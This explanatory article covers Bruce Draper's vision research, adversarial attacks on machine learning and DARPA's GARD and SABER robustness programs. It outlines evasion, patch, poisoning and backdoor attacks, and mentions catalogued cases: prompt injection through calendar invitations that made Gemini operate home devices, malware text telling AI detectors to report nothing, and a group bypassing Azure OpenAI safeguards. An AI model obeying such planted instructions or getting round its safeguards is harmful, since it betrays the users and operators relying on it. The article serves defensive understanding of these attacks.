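# Bruce Draper on adversarial robustness and DARPA's GARD program

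## Bruce Draper's career and vision research, and what an adversarial attack is

Bruce Draper is a computer vision researcher who chairs the computer science department at Colorado State University. From 2019 to 2023 he was a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. His programs there included Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which paid universities and companies to find ways to defend machine learning systems against opponents who try to fool them.

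Draper's views on adversarial attacks carry weight mainly because of where he has worked. The best-known attacks on neural networks came out of computer vision, and Draper had spent about three decades in that field when he took over GARD. He then spent four years funding and questioning the people who attack and defend such systems. But his CV lists his twenty most-cited papers, and none is about adversarial attacks. They are mostly about recognizing faces, following objects through video and measuring how well programs do these tasks.

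Draper earned his first degree at Yale in 1984 and his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993. He writes in *Research Background* that his thesis was about using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take next, to control the steps by which a computer interprets an image. He stayed at Amherst until 1996, working on unmanned ground vehicles, the forerunners of self-driving cars, under a DARPA program. He then moved to Colorado State, where he and Ross Beveridge ran the Computer Vision Lab until 2019.

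Draper managed five programs at DARPA. He created two of them, one that used augmented reality to guide people through tasks such as battlefield medicine and one that studied the geometry of what neural networks learn. He inherited the other three, including GARD. He returned to Colorado State as department chair in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 he chaired a committee that serves the DARPA office where he had worked.

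### Measuring face recognition

The lab began work on evaluating face recognition in 2000 with DARPA's sponsorship, according to Colorado State University's *Research page for Ross Beveridge*. A year later, it released the CSU Face Identification Evaluation System, open-source software that users had downloaded more than 24,000 times, according to the university's *Biography page for Ross Beveridge*.

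The software answered a practical problem. Suppose one laboratory reports 85% accuracy for its method and another reports 88% for a rival. The second method may be better. But the second laboratory may also have cropped its photographs more carefully, or tested on people who happen to be easy to tell apart. Beveridge, Bolme and colleagues (2005), in *The CSU face identification evaluation system*, described a package that put four algorithms through the same image preparation and the same scripted experiments:

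- eigenfaces, which describes each face as a weighted mix of a few standard patterns (the statistical technique behind it is principal components analysis, or PCA);
- a version of eigenfaces with a further step, linear discriminant analysis, that emphasizes whatever separates one person from another;
- a classifier that takes the difference between two photographs and judges whether it is typical of one person photographed twice or of two people;
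- elastic bunch graph matching, which compares small patches around landmarks such as the eyes.

Even with identical preparation, one algorithm can outscore another by chance. A three-point lead on a few hundred people can vanish on a different few hundred, so the lab also needed statistics to show whether a lead was real. In 2001 Beveridge, Draper and two co-authors published such a comparison of two of these methods, using tests that assume nothing about the shape of the underlying distribution. They later worked with the statistician Geof Givens and with Jonathon Phillips of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on covariate analysis, which estimates how much factors such as age, expression or image resolution raise or lower an algorithm's performance.

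The same group, with colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas, then built a test that deliberately varied how hard the photographs were to match. Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition*, started with 9,307 frontal photographs of 570 people, taken outdoors or in hallways without studio lighting. All came from one model of camera and one academic year. To grade pairs of photographs, the team combined the similarity scores of three of the best algorithms from NIST's 2006 vendor test. For each person, they put the highest-scoring pairs in the Good set, the lowest-scoring pairs in the Ugly set and pairs with about average scores in the Bad set. The two photographs in a matching pair always came from different days.

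Each set has the same 437 people and the same number of photographs of each person, which makes 3,297 pairs showing one person and 1,173,928 pairs showing two different people. So if an algorithm does worse on the Ugly set, the cause must be the particular photographs and how they are paired, not that the people in it are harder to recognize.

Phillips and colleagues reported the verification rate, the share of matching pairs that an algorithm accepts when its threshold is set to accept one in every thousand non-matching pairs.

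| Set | Three combined algorithms | Baseline algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Bad | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Ugly | 0.15 | 0.07 |

On the Ugly set, a threshold loose enough to accept about 1,170 wrong pairs still accepted only about 500 of the 3,297 right ones. The steep fall in the first column is partly a result of the team having used those same three algorithms to sort the pairs. The second column is better evidence, because the baseline, a refined form of eigenfaces, played no part in the sorting and its performance still fell in the same order.

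The rules of the challenge also forbade training on photographs of anyone in the test. Phillips and colleagues had earlier trained an algorithm on the test's own target images, and it beat the baseline. It lost that advantage when they trained it within the rules.

These figures are now out of date. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes later NIST tests that limit false matches to one in 100,000 or one in a million. In one such comparison, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate. The earlier and later results are not directly comparable because the photographs differ, but the later limit on false matches is at least a hundred times stricter.

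### Tracking, and networks that learn the same features

Draper's most cited paper, *Visual Object Tracking Using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010), had 4,555 citations by August 2025. The paper introduced a filter that follows a moving object through video, needing only a single frame to start and adapting as the object's appearance changes. It ran at 669 frames per second, more than 20 times the rate of the leading methods then, and could pause when something hid the object and resume when it reappeared.

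A later line of work came closer to the inside of neural networks. In 2020 David McNeely-White, a student in the lab, published a paper with Beveridge and Draper under the title *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*. Inception and ResNet are two families of convolutional neural network, the design that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, and their internal layouts differ a good deal. Both work in two stages, which one can write as

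v(x) = C f(x)

Here f turns an image x into a list of one or two thousand numbers, called features, and the matrix C turns those features into a score for each possible label. Almost all of the complexity is in f. The three authors found that they could closely approximate one network's features by applying a linear mapping to the other's, in effect multiplying them by a single fixed matrix.

In a follow-up from the same lab, without Draper, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) found that converting features this way loses little accuracy. For *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, they fitted the matrix on 1.3 million training images, without using the images' labels, by ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that discourages large entries. They then fed one network's converted features into the other's classifier. Inception-v4 labeled 80.4% of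 the validation images correctly with its own classifier and 79.57% through the matrix and ResNet-v2-152's classifier. In the opposite direction, ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.70% to 76.35%. Across ten networks, the median relative loss was 1.9% and the worst was 11.6%. A control network with random, untrained weights never got much above 5% accuracy.

McNeely-White and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their own measure. When two networks share a list of labels, a matrix computed from their classifiers alone can preserve accuracy even if their features have little in common, so high accuracy after conversion is weaker evidence of similar features than it seems. They therefore tested four face recognition networks, which have no fixed list of labels and some of which had trained on entirely different sets of people. Converting features between these networks also largely preserved performance.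 In *Same data, same features*, a thesis on the ten image networks, McNeely-White concluded that the choice of training data and training strategy may matter more than the choice of architecture.

### Adversarial examples

The Ugly face pairs were hard by accident, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often in a way people would not notice, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong.

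Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a paper on automated attacks, give the usual formal definition. Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct class is y. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with the size of d no greater than a limit ε

The limit matters because without it an attacker could swap a picture of a panda for a picture of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers measure the size of d in several ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value may change by more than 8. Another is the Euclidean length of d, which allows a few larger changes if the rest are tiny.

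Finding d is close to ordinary training run in reverse. A developer who trains a network computes how its error varies with each internal weight, then adjusts the weights to bring the error down. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the error varies with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to push the error up. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

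L is the network's error on the image, and the formula changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Each change is too small to see, but the effects of many thousands of them add up. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings d back within the limit after each one. An attacker can try to cause any wrong answer or a particular one.

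In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast episode from the Open Source Initiative, Draper gave the two standard examples of an adversarial attack. In one, someone adds a little noise to a picture of a panda, and the system labels it a gibbon. In the other, someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a self-driving car takes it for a speed limit sign. Draper dated the first papers on the subject to around 2015, but the research began earlier. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 how to produce adversarial examples efficiently by following gradients.

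The panda and the stop sign are both evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. The panda attack changes a digital file, while the stop sign attack is physical and changes the scene a sensor captures. Physical attacks are harder because the change has to keep working at different distances and angles, in different light and through an imperfect camera, so attackers optimize the pattern over many simulated views at once. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else, and black and white stickers that defeated a road sign classifier. The stickers were tested on a classifier, so Draper's example of a car misreading the sign goes a step further than the experiment NIST describes. A common tool for such attacks is the adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern that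 makes a model detect an object that is absent or miss one that is present.

Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model can later be fooled. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker adds images with a small pattern in one corner to the training set and gives them a label of their choice. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an image with that pattern. Developers who gather their training images from the internet are exposed to such attacks, which inspecting the camera or the road sign would not reveal.

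Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradients above directly. Few real opponents know that much, but testers use white-box attacks because they show the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the tester also knows which defense is in place and designs the attack to beat it.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but this is often enough to fool the model. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals and use the resulting images on the real target. These images often fool the target too, so keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. Several of the papers that NIST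 reviews attribute this transfer to overlap in where different models' boundaries between classes lie.

The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Formally, they choose the weights w that minimize the error under the worst permitted change:

minimize over w the average of [ the maximum, over d of size at most ε, of L(f(x + d), y) ]

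The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training, so developers have to run a new attack for each batch of images, which takes a lot of computation. The strength of those attacks limits how robust the model becomes. The model usually also loses some accuracy on unaltered images, a trade-off that NIST calls inherent.

### How Draper came to GARD

Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he had been working in the general area where the first attacks on vision systems appeared, and that when he joined DARPA in 2019 and asked what needed defending, these attacks were one of the problems people raised. Another program manager had just started a project on them and "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly." Draper didn't name the manager, but Hava Siegelmann was GARD's program manager when DARPA announced it and invited proposals. Draper said he took over shortly before work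 on the project began, and his CV marks GARD as a program he inherited. Siegelmann therefore conceived the program, and Draper ran it for most of the years in which researchers carried it out.

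## Draper's warnings about attacks on military and civilian AI

Draper gave his main public warnings about adversarial attacks in four interviews between 2021 and 2023, while he was running GARD. The first was for DARPA's podcast on March 11, 2021. According to DARPA's summary of the episode, *The AI tutor* (2021), two of his programs dealt with "adversarial AI," in which someone might feed a system poisoned data so that it draws the wrong conclusions. He also raised privacy and built-in bias, which are problems even without an attacker.

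Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Draper in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* on January 7, 2022. The goal of an attack, he said, "is to fool an AI system—make it behave incorrectly." The system might misidentify faces, for example, or an attacker might interfere with an AI system that detects conventional attacks. He also worried about the military buying commercial AI without any way to tell whether it was safe.

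Draper gave his fullest account of the threat in a radio interview with Federal News Network. The transcript is undated, but he said that GARD had started about two years earlier and had about two years left. He expected the program to end in 2024, so the interview probably took place around the start of 2022. That date also fits his emphasis on GARD's testing tools, which DARPA (2021) had publicized in December. His interview with the Open Source Initiative came out on February 9, 2023, according to the *Deep Dive* episode list.

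### Camouflage for machines

Draper told Federal News Network that an adversarial attack is "sort of like camouflage for machines." Ordinary camouflage hides a tank from people by making it look like its surroundings. A tank camouflaged against a machine might still look like a tank to people, because the pattern exploits details that affect only the model. When his interviewer, Tom Temin, compared this to the programmers' rule of garbage in, garbage out, Draper replied that the attacker adds only "one grain of sand in just the right spot."

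Draper contrasted adversarial attacks with ordinary hacking. A hacker usually comes in over a network and attacks the operating system or an application, so any connected computer is a possible target. Adversarial attacks are a narrower threat because they work only on machine learning programs, but the attacker doesn't have to break in. A drone that never connects to the internet still has to look at the ground, and anyone who can change what it sees can attack it. An article from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, makes the same point, and in it CSET's Andrew Lohn complains that policymakers have paid too little attention to the risk.

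Draper listed three kinds of attack: an insider changing the images or other inputs before they reach the model, a physical attack such as the sticker on the stop sign, and poisoning. He said academic research before GARD had concentrated on insider attacks, and GARD had extended it to stickers and poisoning. He thought most forms of AI were vulnerable. GARD was working on audio as well as images, and he could imagine an attack on a system that analyzes financial records, although the attacker would first need access to the database.

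The list leaves out a common situation in which an outsider controls the whole input, as when someone submits a file to a malware detector or a selfie to an identity check. Criminals have carried out several attacks this way.

### Satellite images and self-driving cars

Temin raised the military example, mentioning the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's interest in software that picks out objects in satellite images. Draper agreed that an attacker could make such software report objects that weren't there or miss real ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's cyber policy chief, alongside Draper. Her concern was broader. She said that if an adversary could inject uncertainty into any part of a decision that relied on AI, "we're kind of dead in the water."

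In a civilian example of his own, Draper asked the Open Source Initiative's listeners to imagine a near-future city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could defeat the cars' AI could cause crashes all over the city and bring it to a standstill without attacking a military target. This was his main reason why a defense agency should help protect privately owned cars.

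Another of his reasons was that the military more often acquires AI systems than trains its own, so weaknesses in commercial products can become military weaknesses. Companies had little incentive to fix them, since most AI products at the time did things like recommend movies, where a mistake does no real harm. Draper thought this was one reason Silicon Valley had not done more work on defenses, and he expected that to change as AI took over safety-critical jobs. He also didn't want to repeat the history of the internet, when people connected the world's computers before thinking about malicious users and left the defenders "constantly playing catch up."

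Draper doesn't say how the attack in his city scenario would work. A sticker on a stop sign affects only the cars that pass that sign. To cause crashes across a city, an attacker would have to find a pattern that fools many kinds of car and put it in many places, poison the training data behind a widely used model, or break into the cars over a network. Breaking in would be ordinary hacking, and Draper's other example, in which someone disables the brakes on his car, seems to be ordinary hacking too. Poisoning probably fits the city scenario best, because a single act could affect every car that runs the model.

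### Known attacks

When Temin asked whether any of this had happened, Draper said that MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, kept a website of known cases. There weren't many, and most were "mischief, rather than anything life-threatening."

This was a fair summary. MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI, *ATLAS* (2020), includes 13 cases entered that year. MITRE classes nine as exercises, in which researchers or companies carried out the attacks, and four as incidents. One incident was mischief, in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. Another was a serious crime, in which two people in China got past the face recognition on a local government's tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million through a shell company.

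Draper gave the Open Source Initiative a more alarming example, though he seems to have got it wrong. He said that attacks with commercial consequences had begun as early as 2017, and that one of the first victims was a company that made AI malware detection software. The transcript calls it "Syvance," but it is almost certainly Cylance. Draper said malware authors worked out how to fool the detector and then attacked the company's customers.

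MITRE lists the Cylance case as an exercise, dates it to 2019 and attributes it to researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Skylight published its findings on July 18 of that year, and Cylance released a fix three days later. Neither MITRE nor the CERT Coordination Center reports that criminals used the flaw against customers. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight's chief executive called the attack a "world-first" as far as he knew, which would be odd if malware makers had attacked Cylance the same way two years earlier. Draper may have known of another attack that never became public, but he more likely misremembered this one.

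The flaw itself was as serious as he suggested. Skylight's researchers reported that they could disguise about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method. It considered the flaw an example of a general weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution.

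MITRE's catalog has grown a lot since then. MITRE classes 18 of the first 66 cases in the July 2026 edition as incidents, and seven of those date from 2025 or 2026. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a project in which banks, security firms and other companies helped MITRE add more than 20 case studies and expand its coverage of language models and AI agents. So the number of entries is a poor guide to how fast attacks are increasing.

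Most of the recent incidents also differ from the attacks Draper described. In one, a Russian state-backed hacking group targeted Ukraine's security and defense sector with malware that used a language model to write its commands. In another, someone slipped destructive instructions for an AI agent into an Amazon coding tool, but a syntax error stopped them from running. Only one of the seven, a prototype piece of malware, was meant to make a model misjudge its input. It contained text telling AI malware detectors to report that they had found nothing, but this didn't work on the models that Check Point Research tested.

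An incident from December 2022 is a closer match. Researchers at Norton found that fraudsters had altered company logos on fake login pages, apparently to get past a commercial phishing detector. The changes fooled the image model used to detect imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector caught the pages. The fraudsters seem to have edited the logos by hand, without the mathematics researchers use to construct adversarial examples.

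None of the 18 incidents involves a self-driving car or military imagery. The closest to Draper's civilian worry is a 2025 exercise in which SafeBreach researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to operate lights, windows and boilers. In this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker plants text that a language model treats as instructions. It fits Draper's idea of an attack made purely through a system's inputs, although his own examples mostly involved sensors. The catalog must also be missing some attacks because, as Draper told Temin, "when the attackers do well, you don't know you're being attacked."

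### SABER

In March 2025, DARPA launched a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to find out how well these attacks work on real military systems. In a slide presentation for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) wrote that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

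This is only weak evidence that the attacks would fail in the field, because hardly anyone had tried them there. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, also wrote that nobody was yet doing operational red-teaming of AI, in which a friendly team plays the enemy under realistic conditions. Even so, Draper's military warning rested mostly on laboratory results two years after his last interview about GARD.

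SABER also drops Draper's distinction between hacking a computer and fooling a model. Its red team may combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack disrupts the AI. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere, including the sensors, the training database, the model and the data fed to a deployed model.

The plan was for two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team would try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it would try to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. Bastian proposed to score the red team with this formula:

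R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P, and the three θ weights sum to 1. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. With T and C both at 0.5 and equal weights, R is about 1.9. R rises if the team does more damage, or does the same damage faster or at lower cost. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise was to beat the team's starting score by 40%.

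Proposals were due on May 6, 2025, and DARPA planned for 24 months of work, so SABER would finish in mid-2027 at the earliest.

### Regulation and the limits of GARD

The Open Source Initiative asked Draper about the AI policies then being drafted in Europe and the United States. He said he wasn't well qualified to judge specific policies, but that nobody could write sensible rules without measuring the risks. Making an AI system more robust usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so policymakers need to know how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness.

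He gave no figures, but an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of normal inputs and 20% of attacked ones, while a more robust model is right on 90% and 60%. If every mistake does equal harm, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 11% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 1.2%. Draper similarly said that noncritical systems can go into use with weaker defenses, but safety-critical systems need the best available.

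Draper hoped that Armory, GARD's software for testing how well a system withstands attack, would supply the measurements. It could supply some of them, but regulators can't use such tests to estimate how often attacks will happen, and there are too few known cases to provide an estimate either. He also acknowledged that theory lagged behind practice. Users of encryption can judge their security partly from the length of the key, and he said that AI had no equivalent.

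Draper thought insurers also had a stake in the question, because they might have to pay when a vulnerable self-driving car crashed. He wanted some regulation, but not so much that it would "cripple the industry" or stop people from using AI. He didn't know where the right balance was and didn't propose a specific rule.

When the host asked whether GARD also covered dangerous uses of AI, Draper said the program dealt with adversaries who stop a system from working as intended. He left the separate question of where people should use systems that "behave as advertised" to ethicists, regulators and policy experts. By that standard, the malware used against Ukraine falls outside GARD, because the language model did what its users asked.

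The distinction is harder to apply to models with built-in safeguards, because misusing them can require defeating the safeguards first. MITRE's catalog includes a group that bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and supplied its tools to people who wanted to make illicit images.

### Since leaving DARPA

There is little public record of Draper discussing adversarial attacks since 2023. *Bruce Draper*, a Colorado State University page for journalists seeking experts, lists adversarial AI as an area of special expertise, but his later remarks have been more general. At a campus AI event on March 28, in 2024 or later, he argued that AI should augment people's work, not replace it, according to the university's report. He predicted further revolutions in AI within months and years, saying, "Buckle up, it's not over yet." The security warnings in the report came from other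 speakers.

A bibliography titled *Bruce A. Draper* lists only one paper after 2021, *Metacognitive AI: Framework and the Case for a Neurosymbolic Approach*, from a 2024 conference. Metacognitive AI usually means systems that monitor their own reasoning, and a neurosymbolic approach combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Draper was scheduled to give a short faculty research talk at Colorado State University on September 21, 2026.

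## GARD's goals, its scoring and the contest between attack and defense

Siegelmann announced GARD on February 6, 2019, in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. Some press reports, including NDTV's coverage and BreezyScroll's *Pentagon developing tech to stop AI powered killing machines from going rogue*, date the program to 2022, but researchers were about halfway through the work by then.

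DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), came six days after the announcement and described an arms race that attackers were winning. Researchers kept building defenses against particular attacks, and others kept getting around them, often with less knowledge of the target. Researchers were growing pessimistic, and some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks might be unavoidable. DARPA thought adversarial training was promising, but it was slow and protected a model only against the kind of change used in training. For example, a model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object.

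DARPA set three goals for GARD: a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios. Each scenario would specify what the attacker knew and could change, and each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. To keep the tests objective, DARPA would not let an organization that developed defenses also build the testbed.

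The plan covered 48 months in three phases. The first lasted 12 months and dealt with single sensors, such as one camera or one microphone. The second and third lasted 18 months each. The second added several sensors of the same kind, and the third added mixtures such as audio with video. Every defense team had to protect still images, plus audio, video or both. One team, led by Intel with Georgia Tech, tried to improve object detection by using consistency across space, time and meaning.

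DARPA excluded data theft, ordinary cybersecurity, random noise and methods that only detect attacks. It also excluded military systems and datasets, because GARD was basic research. So although Draper often spoke about military risks, GARD could not measure them. This helps explain why DARPA still lacked evidence from the field when it launched SABER in 2025.

GARD's researchers also could not invent attacks. They had to rely on published ones, although the testbed team could adapt these to each scenario. A defense that stops every published attack may still fail against one designed to beat it.

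### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA based its two main scores on four measurements:

- N is accuracy with no attack and no defense.
- P is accuracy under attack with no defense.
- M is accuracy under attack with the new defense.
- B is accuracy under attack with a baseline defense, such as standard adversarial training.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

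DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A useless defense scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defense with the baseline:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Any DIBD above 1 means that the new defense restores more accuracy than the baseline does. Teams had to exceed these targets:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
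|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The final targets for sound and video are strange because a defense can meet them only if the baseline is very weak. Dividing DFOM by DIBD gives (B − P) / (N − P), the share of the loss that the baseline restores. If M is at most N, DFOM can't exceed 1, so a DIBD of 100 is possible only when the baseline restores at most 1% of the loss. Against a baseline that restores 10%, even a perfect defense gets a DIBD of 10. For images, a DIBD of 3 is impossible if the baseline restores more than a third.

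DARPA may have expected very weak baselines for sound, since it knew of no published defenses against physical audio attacks. But a target like this gets harder to reach whenever someone improves the baseline, and if the baseline doesn't help, B equals P and DIBD is undefined. DFOM is the more useful score.

Neither score measures how much a defense reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking, which is the trade-off Draper wanted policymakers to know about. DARPA did plan to consider other drawbacks, including computing time and energy. It also wanted scores to meet the targets in "the 90th percentile" across random samples of inputs. It probably meant that nine in ten samples should meet the targets, but taken literally, the rule requires only the best tenth to meet them.

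### A worked example: Segment and Complete

Segment and Complete, which protects object detectors from adversarial patches, is one defense with enough published data to try the formulas on. It finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the image to an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) acknowledge support from GARD in *Segment and Complete*.

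The first step uses a segmenter, a small neural network that predicts whether each pixel belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 attacked images. They then attacked the segmenter with patches designed to evade it, and trained it to find those too.

The second step fills gaps in the segmenter's mask. Suppose the patch is a square with sides of s pixels. The algorithm checks every square of that size in the image and counts the pixels where that square differs from the segmenter's mask. If the count is at most a fraction γ of s², the algorithm blacks out the whole square. This guarantees that the final mask covers the entire patch, provided the segmenter's mask differed from the true patch by no more than that many pixels. The segmenter may not get that close, and even if it does, the detector may still not find the right objects.

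Liu and colleagues scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. With a lower confidence threshold, it finds more of the real objects but also raises more false alarms. Average precision summarizes what share of its detections are correct as the threshold falls through its full range and the detector finds more of the objects, and mAP averages this over the types of object. In these tests, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

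On 1,000 everyday photographs from a collection called COCO, the undefended detector scored 49.0 without an attack and 14.4 with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. With Segment and Complete it scored 45.0 under attack. Treating mAP as accuracy:

DFOM = (45.0 − 14.4) / (49.0 − 14.4) = 30.6 / 34.6 ≈ 0.88

That attacker targeted only the detector. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the whole system, including the defense. The DFOM columns below apply GARD's formula to their results for illustration and are not official GARD scores.

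| Defense | mAP, no attack | mAP, ordinary attack | mAP, adaptive attack | DFOM, ordinary | DFOM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

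JPEG compression shows how much the choice of attack matters. It seems to restore two-thirds of the loss, but only a tenth against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defense. Segment and Complete's score barely drops under adaptive attack. Most of its strength comes from the second round of training, which raised the segmenter's score under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5. Having the algorithm also fill in the squares raised the score to 44.0.

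With adversarial training as the baseline, the adaptive results give:

DIBD = (44.0 − 14.4) / (18.6 − 14.4) = 29.6 / 4.2 ≈ 7.0

Segment and Complete would comfortably beat GARD's final DIBD target for images but miss the DFOM target of 0.95. Even a perfect defense would score only 8.2 on DIBD here. The DIBD score is also unstable because its denominator is so small. Shifting each of the three scores behind it by one standard deviation can move it anywhere from about 5 to about 10.

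The defense did somewhat worse on xView, a public set of overhead images closer to the satellite pictures that worried Draper. Against the largest patches, the adaptive results give a DFOM of about 0.77, and the detector scored only 27.2 without an attack. Less visible patches also weakened the defense.

Liu and colleagues also tested 138 real photographs of six printed patches. The patches made the undefended detector report the object the attacker wanted in 11 photographs (7.97%), and Segment and Complete cut this to three (2.17%). The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the digital tests. The sample is small, and the people who made the patches designed them to fool other detectors, not to beat this defense.

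DARPA doesn't seem to have published any team's scores against the GARD targets. The program's web page, *GARD*, lists tools and a dataset but no results. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the program had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, but the article includes no figures. Intel Labs has released the code for the defenses it submitted with Georgia Tech, so outsiders could test those.

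### Draper's view of the arms race

Despite the word "guaranteeing" in GARD's name, Draper told the Open Source Initiative in 2023 that there is always "a game of cat and mouse" between attackers and defenders. He didn't think anyone could devise one defense that would be "perfect forever," because that had never happened in ordinary cyber defense. He hoped instead that developers would adopt a shared library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so that when someone invented a new attack, others could quickly write a defense and distribute it to everyone.

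Siegelmann had set a more ambitious goal in DARPA's launch announcement, where she said that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived." Draper came close to this around the start of 2022, when he told Federal News Network that GARD's goal was a theory that would defend against every possible attack, including those nobody had thought of yet. A year later he said that the mathematics still had "a long way to go."

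GARD's aim and its progress report differ without necessarily contradicting each other, but theory and quick updates protect against different things. Quick updates help only after someone has noticed an attack, and Draper had warned that the best attacks go unnoticed. The theory was supposed to protect against those attacks.

Draper said AI lacked a counterpart to key length in encryption. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, so a user can estimate how much work a break-in would take. DFOM can't provide a similar estimate because it describes only how a defense performed against the attacks that testers ran.

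### Geometries of Learning

Draper created a second program, Geometries of Learning, to work on the theory. According to his CV, its goal was to better predict how neural networks behave in unfamiliar conditions. DARPA invited proposals in January 2022 and limited each award to $1 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts Geometries of Learning (GoL) funding opp*. The Center for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence's *Antil & Berry studying Geometries Of Learning (GoL)* describes one funded project, which ran from April 2022 to August 2023.

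The program started from a geometric idea. An image with a million pixel values is a point in a space with a million dimensions. Nearly all of that space is random noise, and natural images occupy a tiny part of it. If a cup slowly turns in front of a camera, its images trace a curve through the space. Mathematicians call such curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents manifolds. An ordinary classifier has to label every point in the space, including the noise, and DARPA hypothesized that this makes it easy to fool. A network restricted to the manifold of natural images might be safer.

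Gong, Turaga and colleagues introduced 12 papers on the subject in their editorial *Geometries of learning* (2025) and thanked Draper for his "vision and leadership." One of the papers found that a linear mapping can relate different networks' internal representations of adversarial images, much as Draper's lab had found for ordinary images. The researchers used this result to detect attacks on several networks with one simple classifier.

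Mahler and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest version of DARPA's hypothesis. They generated adversarial images that stay on an approximation of the manifold, and these still fooled trained classifiers. Restricting a network to natural-looking images might therefore stop only some attacks. Gong and colleagues called the theory of neural networks under-explored two years after Draper had made the same complaint.

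### Robustness research in 2025 and 2026

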